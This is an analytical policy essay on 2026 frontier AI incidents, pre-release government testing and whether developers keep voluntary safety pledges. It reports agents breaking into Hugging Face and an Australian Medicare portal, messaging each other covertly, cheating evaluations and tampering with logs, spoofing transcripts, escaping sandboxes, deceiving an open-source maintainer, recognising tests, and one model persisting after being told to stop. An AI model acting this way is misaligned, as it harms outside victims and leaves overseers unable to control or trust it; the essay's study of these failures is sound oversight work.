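Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company disabled under the US restrictions of June 2026, came closest to depending on an institute's verdict. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that the order came three days after the launch. Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak that led to the order. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other models could reproduce the results, but it added a new layer of protection. The company said this blocked the technique about 99 per cent of the time.

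CAISI evaluated both the original and the new safeguards before Fable 5 returned, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

This is the best public example of a government body checking a repair. As a result of the repair, customers now get a less capable model when their requests trigger the new safeguards. Anthropic also agreed to give government agencies more early access to future models, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*. The episode doesn't show that testing before release works, because Amazon, not CAISI, found the weakness, and the model was already on sale by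 then.

OpenAI delayed two other releases in 2026. It delayed the wider rollout of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Republic World, which did not mention any finding by CAISI. It also delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cyber capability, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI said its own investigation had led it to conclude that Astra had crossed its critical threshold.

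The public record contains no case in which a pre-launch finding by AISI or CAISI delayed or stopped a release. This may have happened privately, since a company that postponed a launch by a week to fix a flaw would have little reason to announce it, and AISI keeps many of its findings confidential. Still, no published example supports the claim that the voluntary system keeps unsafe models off the market.

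It is also unclear what OpenAI changed in response to AISI's findings on Astra. The company released the model with monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever customers use it with tools, which is relevant to those findings. But OpenAI wrote in the system card that its internal use of Astra had shaped these safeguards, though AISI may have influenced them too.

### The limits of testing before release

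No one has compared tested models with similar untested ones, which would be necessary to measure how much the agreements help. Such a comparison would be difficult because frontier models are few and differ in many ways, and the companies that cooperate most with institutes may also be the ones that already take the most care. A repaired jailbreak is good evidence that one weakness was fixed, but weak evidence of how many others would have reached the public without AISI, or how many did anyway.

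The published results would also make models look better than they are if developers tended to withhold the ones likely to do badly. AISI has no pre-launch result for Mythos 5.1 because the model was withheld, but that isn't evidence of such a tendency, since US policy may have been the reason.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, which AISI calls the main limitation of its Astra results. It might behave well while it thinks testers are watching and badly afterwards, or it might attack more freely than it would on the internet because it has worked out that nothing around it is real. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI judged it "possible" that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, which is about as strong a conclusion as the evidence supports.

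Hiding a test from a model is difficult. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described placing an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, on the institute's research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

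AISI had switched off Astra's classifiers, so 29.2 per cent isn't an estimate of how often the model would complete such an attack in ordinary use. To estimate that, testers would have to run the finished product on ordinary work many times, because serious misbehaviour there is presumably rare.

Testers don't always get the time they need. AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but AISI could not complete the agent tests that would have shown whether these abilities mattered in practice. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that limited testing time reduced the depth of AISI's analysis.

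Even a long test before release can come too late, because a company may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements, and that it would work with government agencies to test the model's capabilities. So OpenAI was already using Astra internally before that round of government testing.

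The case of Mythos Preview shows why it matters when an institute tests a model. Anthropic's system card described earlier versions taking reckless and unauthorised actions in pursuit of goals that users had set, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. One version escaped from a restricted environment and then described its method on public websites. An institute that received only the finished model would have had to rely on Anthropic to report this behaviour.

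## What happened when models misbehaved in 2026

Most of the misbehaviour that became public in 2026 happened during training or testing, often in models or settings that customers never used. Government institutes rarely see that work, and their agreements with developers played little part in uncovering the misbehaviour. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed first. In several other cases, the developer found the activity in its own records weeks later and then decided whom to tell.

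### The alerts before Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during tests of how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the prototype accounted for most of the activity. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

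OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had several chances to intervene earlier:

- On or around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, a second alert followed the crash of a shared internal service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
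- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI's monitoring tools did much of what they were installed to do, but the people who saw the alerts didn't stop the tests, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand what the messages meant. If an outside evaluator under the White House Accord had checked only whether the tools raised alerts, OpenAI's controls could have passed in June.

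Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests. On 20 July the two companies compared what they had found and discovered that the credentials OpenAI's agents had collected were the ones Hugging Face had lost. OpenAI made its role public a day later. It had told Hugging Face within a day of making the connection, nine days after the intrusion began.

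Finding every running copy of the model took longer, and only OpenAI could have done it. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family. They then discovered another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

OpenAI later ran the review system it uses for customers' agents over records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had left this system out of the tests because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a good reason to remove filters that block a model's actions, but a weaker one for removing a monitor that only alerts a person, since the model can work just as well while being monitored.

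No public account credits a government institute with helping to find or stop the intrusion. AISI and CAISI test the models that developers offer them, and OpenAI had no plans to release this one.

### Intrusions during outside testing

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It had found the intrusions by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The models' task was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic contacted the three organisations but didn't name them publicly.

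On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company because of a misconfiguration in tests run by Irregular, a start-up that tests AI models' security. Irregular said the incident involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Models from three developers had now carried out intrusions during one contractor's tests, and the public learned of them over seven weeks. In 2023 the companies had told the White House they would share information about risks through a forum. A quick warning there about the first case might have led the other developers to check their own tests, but the companies had set no deadline for sharing incidents.

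AISI also failed to contain the agents in its July cyber challenge. In ten of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. Agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) dates the challenge to 28 July and reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

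AISI accepted part of the blame. The challenge was deliberately hard, and misconfigurations sometimes led agents to believe that it had no permitted solution. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions for solving the task properly. AISI said it would consider monitoring future tests as they ran. Live monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner.

A voluntary arrangement clearly mattered in this case, because AISI was testing both models in configurations that weren't commercially available. Its access helped reveal the behaviour, and AISI published an account within nine days. The access also gave the agents an opportunity to deceive strangers. The published British memoranda don't cover what AISI owes to people harmed by its tests.

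Anthropic published its review of the incident on 23 October. The Associated Press reports that the company found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". The model persisted even after Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. A developer can't count on such an agent to stop when told. Someone has to end the process or cut off its access, which requires a person or an automatic system to be monitoring the agent.

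### Government websites and a police tip line

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed earlier training and testing to look for other victims. On 25 September it said that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. They had used publicly available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and OpenAI found no evidence of a compromise. Transluce reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

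Three days later, Transluce told the Canadian government about failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts resembled other activity that Transluce's researchers had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but they couldn't confidently link these to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings, and the government saw no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. Outsiders can evidently find some misbehaviour without a developer's help, but they usually need the developer's logs to establish whose agent it was.

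In another case, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might know something about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Filling in the form involved no hacking and, like the overnight agent's login, took so little skill that the cyber tests President Trump ordered in June would not flag the model.

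| Incident | Who found it | First disclosure on record | Days after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | 9 |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | Anthropic, in old test runs | Public on 30 July | — |
| Meta's model and another company | — | Public on 5 August | — |
| AISI's cyber challenge, 28 July | AISI | Public by 6 August | At most 9 |
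| OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal, 19 June Australian time | OpenAI, in old training and test runs | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September | 83 |
| Google's Gemini and three companies, May | — | Public on 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry | At least 110 |
| OpenAI's agents and US government websites | OpenAI; Transluce for the Education Department | Public on 25 September | — |
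| Attempts on Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Transluce | Transluce told the government on 28 September | 123 and 111 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Philadelphia police, 18 July | — | Public on 9 October | 83 |

A dash means that the Associated Press timeline doesn't give the information. Some victims may have heard privately before the dates shown.

In most of these cases there is no sign that anyone interrupted the model. The developers that found incidents in old records were reviewing runs that had already finished. OpenAI acted earlier with GPT-6.1 Astra, delaying its release on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

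### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the real incident most like the example of the overnight agent that borrowed a haulage firm's servers. OpenAI had asked an internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company expected its models to answer such questions from published statistics.

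The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by the government agency Services Australia, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

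Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. All dates in this table are in Australian time.

| Date | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal at around 4–5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
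| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) gives the more familiar figure of 84 days for the delay. It counts from 18 June, the US date of the access, to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the gap is 83 days. The exact day OpenAI discovered the access isn't public. The company has said "mid-August", and the documents show only that its security team had written up the incident by 12 August.

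OpenAI took at most 54 days to find the access and then at least 29 to report it. The delay in finding it is partly excusable because OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs, although better monitoring might have caught the agent in June. The delay in reporting it is much harder to defend. During those 29 days, OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face, which included a plan to decide who would coordinate "affected-party notifications where appropriate". Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, also met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Nothing public shows whether Altman knew about the breach then.

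OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and nobody there read it for almost 36 hours. The agency then took several days to confirm the problem, and nine days passed before senior officials and the national institute knew. The Australian government was responsible for those nine days, though OpenAI could probably have shortened them by phoning a senior official.

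The email was also incomplete. OpenAI said in it that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement later in September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, as is normal in an investigation. Still, an agency that relied on the email might have decided it didn't need to change any passwords.

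OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was extending its review back to November 2025.

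### What each arrangement would have required

Australia's published memorandum was with Anthropic, so it didn't cover OpenAI's model, and the Accord didn't exist until 29 September. It is still worth asking what OpenAI would have had to do if the Accord, a British-style memorandum, California's SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice had applied.

| Arrangement | Does the case fit? | Whom OpenAI would have had to tell | By when |
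|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Yes | A committee of its own board | No deadline |
| A British-style memorandum | It defines no incidents | Nobody | No deadline |
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | Nobody | — |
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful | The EU's AI Office, if the case did fit | 17 August at the latest |

**The Accord** fits best because its promise about unintended access covers training, and OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI would have had to fix its controls, and its reviewers would have reported to the board, but the company would not have had to tell Australia.

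A memorandum like those Britain signed in 2025 would have given OpenAI's staff officials they already knew in the Australian government. That might have saved much of the time the email spent being passed up to more senior officials. It would not have shortened the 29 days before OpenAI sent the email, because the memoranda do not require developers to report incidents.

The case meets none of SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. Even if the case had qualified, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services.

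The EU Code comes closest to setting a useful deadline, giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, it would have had to report it by 17 August, which was 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. But OpenAI could have argued that the Code didn't apply, because the model was internal and had never been on the EU market. It could also have argued that the breach wasn't serious, and Albanese himself described it as minor.

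None of these arrangements would have obliged OpenAI to tell Services Australia, the only organisation that could fix the vulnerability in its portal. A developer's report to a regulator may eventually reach the victim, but only if the regulator passes it on, and a Californian or European office might not know whom to contact in the Australian government.

The case changed Australian policy. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and set up a regulator that can impose penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether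 to notify victims.

HeadTopics also reports that companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties. This would ease the fear of self-incrimination that weakens the American laws. The government hasn't announced how long companies would have to report. A deadline that starts when the company discovers the incident would have addressed the 29 days OpenAI took to report after discovery, but not the 54 days before discovery.

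### Security failure or loss of control

OpenAI changed its description of the Hugging Face intrusion over the summer. It called the intrusion a "security incident" in the title of its first notice, on 21 July. By 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it was describing the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. California's attorney general calls the same events a loss of control.

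A lot of evidence supports the first description. The agents used credentials that people had left exposed online, and OpenAI's staff didn't act on alerts they had. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. If this is the whole explanation, companies can prevent a repeat with measures that security engineers already understand, such as stricter network controls and a rule about who must stop a suspicious test.

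OpenAI's tests of its production safeguards offer some support for this view. When OpenAI repeated the hacking tests with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI made this measurement itself after the incident, using a test it designed for the purpose, so an outside evaluator should check it.

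But the security failure that let the agents out doesn't explain why they tried to get out. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that produced the models, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In a summary of the outside investigators' report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. These findings are more troubling than OpenAI's, because an agent that only wanted the answers would have had less reason to try to trick the scoring system.

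Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, Fortune (2026) reported in July. This is probably right, and it is useful evidence that the models didn't want to do harm. But it isn't very reassuring. Even without ill will, the agent took Hugging Face's credentials and private code because that seemed to help with a test.

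The first week of July is the best evidence that OpenAI needed to treat this as more than a security problem. On 5 and 6 July the company responded as a security team should after a break-in, by taking the affected service offline, blocking the vulnerable routes and reporting the flaw to the supplier. It then restarted the tests, and agents got past the new barriers within two days. The security fix had not changed their behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI eventually concluded it had failed at alignment as much as at security.

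"Loss of control" still seems too strong as Bengio and colleagues use the term, since OpenAI could shut the agents down. For several weeks, though, it didn't know what they were doing. That is serious, because a company can't correct an agent whose actions it hasn't noticed, but it is a different problem from an agent that resists every attempt to stop it.

There is a similar argument about whether the Medicare incident was a hack. Novaknown objects to Albanese's use of the word because the portal was public and existed to give anyone aggregate statistics. Kwon called the Australian breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". But OpenAI acknowledged in its email that the model had made the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. Most people would call that hacking if a person did it, even if the files were of little interest.

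A company that logs such an event as a security incident will send it to people who repair servers, and they may never ask whether the model needs retraining. If the company calls it a loss of control, that phrase may be used against it in a lawsuit. A reporting law can avoid the argument over what to call the event by defining an incident by what the model did, such as entering a system without authorisation.

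### What the reports can't show

When these incidents became public depended more on when companies looked for them than on when models misbehaved. The incidents happened from May to July, but most of the disclosures came after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI found the Medicare access because it had started searching its old records. If agents had misbehaved just as often in 2025 and nobody had searched, the public record would not show it.

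Anthropic found three incidents in more than 141,000 runs, or roughly one in 47,000, but this rate is a poor measure of how often its models misbehave. Many of those runs may have given the agent no way to reach the internet, and so no opportunity to intrude on outside systems. The count also includes only intrusions that Anthropic's review could recognise. The rate can't be compared with OpenAI's record, because OpenAI searched a different and much larger set of runs and looked for different things.

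A lack of reported incidents also does not show that a developer is safe. The Associated Press timeline lists incidents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, but none from xAI or any Chinese developer. Those developers' models might behave better, or the developers might have found fewer incidents because they keep poorer logs or searched less thoroughly.

Most of the evidence comes from the developers, and outside investigators have worked within limits the developers set. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The published report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), lists a longer period, starting on 26 June. Neither period includes May, when the agents began leaving messages for one another, or the renewed activity inside OpenAI's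 systems on 19 July. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

Even a complete set of logs might be inaccurate. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, meaning they contained a false record of events. An investigator who doesn't know which transcripts are false has to check them against other evidence, such as the victim's server records, so there is good reason to involve the victim early.

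Companies also revise their incident reports as they learn more. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by Dubach, notes that OpenAI updated its public report to add limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues that such changes aren't a failure of public reporting as long as the company dates and explains them. That seems right, since a rule that punished companies for correcting an early report would encourage them to delay reporting.

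METR has documented 44 cases in which agents escaped from tests, fabricated results or did things their users didn't want, according to The Decoder. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and study their training data, so they could repeat an incident under different conditions and find its cause. Nobody can do that from a company's written account.

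## Whether developers keep voluntary promises

Outsiders can easily check a promise to publish a report, but most promises about misbehaving models concern what happens inside the company. Researchers who score companies against their pledges therefore rely mainly on published documents. They have found that companies differ widely, that most safety frameworks are vague, and that revisions usually weaken existing commitments. These studies can't establish how often developers do what they promised.

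### The 2023 pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. The team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws, and answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

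The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 memoranda with the institute now called CAISI.

Wang and colleagues report that 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft and that none of the others scored above 67 per cent. They give the average as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results, but only the lower figure is possible with those scores.

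Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them did so because they made no models of that kind. A score of zero can also be misleading, since the researchers acknowledge that some companies may have kept their promises without publishing any evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to explain how.

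### Safety frameworks and grades

The frameworks that companies promised at Seoul were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, later found twelve published frameworks and six signatories that still had none. They scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 per cent. Most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use, since a company that copied the best one on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

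The frameworks were particularly weak on loss of control. Developers typically described research they might pursue rather than safeguards they would apply. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell later whether a company broke its promise.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a demanding standard and scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. They disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

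The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. No company got higher than a C+. The indicators cover user privacy and military work as well as safety commitments, so an F does not mean that the panel found a company had broken a pledge.

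Panel members chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute published only the averages, so readers can't see how much the members disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral complained that the approach penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls.

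The four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) also took the bottom four places. They may well be the least careful of the nine, but they could also have scored lower partly because the panel knew less about them.

The table shows how the six signatories of the White House Accord did in these three studies.

| Company | 2023 pledges, Wang and colleagues | Safety framework, Stelling and colleagues | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
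|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83 per cent and 33 per cent are compatible because the studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for any adequate public evidence that a company had taken a step, while Stelling and colleagues compared the company's written plans with those of industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. The rankings are more informative than the scores themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI rank ahead of the other companies in all three.

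### What documents can't show

A company that does more than it publishes will score too low. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 models had their own published safety result, and only nine had one by launch. The count is good evidence that customers know very little about these models, but weak evidence of how much testing took place, because the companies may have tested many of the other models privately.

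A company can also get too high a score by making promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports its tests.

The AI Safety Index panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. When the institute stopped collecting evidence for the index on 3 June, an OpenAI team had known for about a week about the unauthorised activity that led up to the Hugging Face intrusion, but nobody outside the company could have taken that into account.

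Scoring a developer's conduct requires different evidence from scoring its documents. If the developer of the overnight agent had written in its framework that it monitors agents during internal use, a scorer would award the point based on the document alone. To score conduct, the scorer would check that night's logs to see whether a monitor raised an alert, whether anyone responded, and when somebody called the haulage firm.

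*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors with deep, secure access to such non-public information. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that outside checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks were still limited, and that no standardised external audits existed. OpenAI's four embedded assessors won't fill this gap.

Audits of conduct also have a disadvantage, which is that readers have to trust the auditor, whereas they can check a score based on public documents by reading the documents themselves. The two kinds of study work best together, when developers publish promises specific enough for an auditor to test.

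### Google's missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) pointed out that in 2023 the company had promised the White House a report on every major public release that advanced the state of the art. At the Seoul summit it had also promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing.

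Google published a 17-page document with specific test results on 28 April, 34 days after the release. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Fortune (2025) reported that in August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

Google DeepMind told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research. This addressed the complaint that Google hadn't said who tested the model. But Google had given AISI the model only after releasing it, so AISI's findings could not have affected the launch.

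Google could argue that publishing the report late did not break its promise, because the Seoul text sets no deadline. That reading may be right, but it would make the promise nearly useless to a customer who had to decide in March whether to use the model. The parliamentarians' complaint seems fair to me given the purpose of the commitment, but weaker given its wording.

Less than four months after the letter, Google DeepMind signed the memorandum giving AISI priority access. There is no evidence that the letter caused this, though public criticism is one of the few consequences a company faces for falling short of a voluntary promise.

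### Promises that companies rewrite

A company can also withdraw a promise instead of breaking it. Anthropic used to pledge in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it would pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

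Anthropic's reason was that a developer that stops while less careful rivals carry on loses ground to them and may not make the world any safer. This argument has some force, and it fits Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down together.

But a company is most tempted to skip a safeguard when rivals are close behind, so the new condition removes the pledge to pause when it matters most. The condition also looks hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to halt any model whose risks exceeded its thresholds.

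The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time. If every company waits for the others, none has to stop. Companies may still do more than they have promised, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

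*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often such changes happen and whether companies acknowledge them. It compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers, commitment by commitment. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document, though companies also added 173 new commitments.

For eight of the revisions, the company had published an account of what changed. These accounts were not specific enough for a reader to identify 64 per cent of the material changes. The figure falls to 30 per cent if mentioning the general area of a change is counted as enough. Companies left out 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one.

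Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments in version 3.0. But by the stricter count, its explanation left out 58 of the revision's 86 material changes. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

In the trial version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 has only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and OpenAI did not include this difference in its twelve-item list of changes.

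Zhu's exact percentages deserve some caution because Anthropic's Claude models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently. The models agreed least about whether a company had properly announced a change, which is the judgement behind the 64 per cent figure. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers that figure to 49 per cent. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment is more reliable, because it held when two other Claude models classified a sample. Zhu also stresses that an unannounced change doesn't prove an intention to conceal.

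California already requires large developers that change their frameworks to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Zhu recommends also requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little effort and would stop an auditor from unknowingly testing a company against a weaker promise than the one it originally made.

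### When reporting an incident pays

A simple model helps explain the financial incentive that might lead even a well-meaning company to conceal an incident. Suppose only the developer knows about the incident, and it cares only about money. Reporting costs it C in lost business, legal fees and staff time. If it conceals the incident, there is a chance p that someone exposes it later, at a loss L. Concealment therefore costs p × L on average, and the developer gains by reporting only if p × L is greater than C.

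The figures below are invented.

| Situation | C, cost of reporting | L, loss if exposed | Reporting pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting, no fine | $50 million | $400 million | 12.5% |
| Confidential reporting | $10 million | $400 million | 2.5% |
| Public reporting, $100 million fine for concealment | $50 million | $500 million | 10% |
| Confidential reporting and the fine | $10 million | $500 million | 2% |

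In this example, making reports confidential lowers the threshold far more than the fine does. A government using fines alone would have to fine the developer $1.6 billion for concealment to bring the threshold down to 2.5 per cent. California's maximum fine of $1 million would lower it only from 12.5 per cent to about 12.47 per cent.

The result depends on the assumption that confidentiality removes most of what a company loses by reporting. If most of the loss comes from fixing the problem or delaying a launch, secrecy won't help much.

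The model also treats p as fixed, although a company can make exposure less likely by keeping poor logs and tightly limiting outside evaluators. Exposure is more likely when the victim has good security, as Hugging Face does, and a developer that expects its victim to notice has a strong reason to contact it first.

A more serious omission is that the developer must find an incident before it can decide whether to report it. A large fine for concealing known incidents may discourage a company from searching its old records, so the fine works better alongside a duty to monitor.

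The developer's calculation also leaves out harm to anyone else. The haulage firm could lose far more than $50 million if a criminal found the same password, but the developer would count that loss only if it expected to be sued or shamed. Besides reporting fully or staying silent, a company can report late, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, or leave out the worst details.

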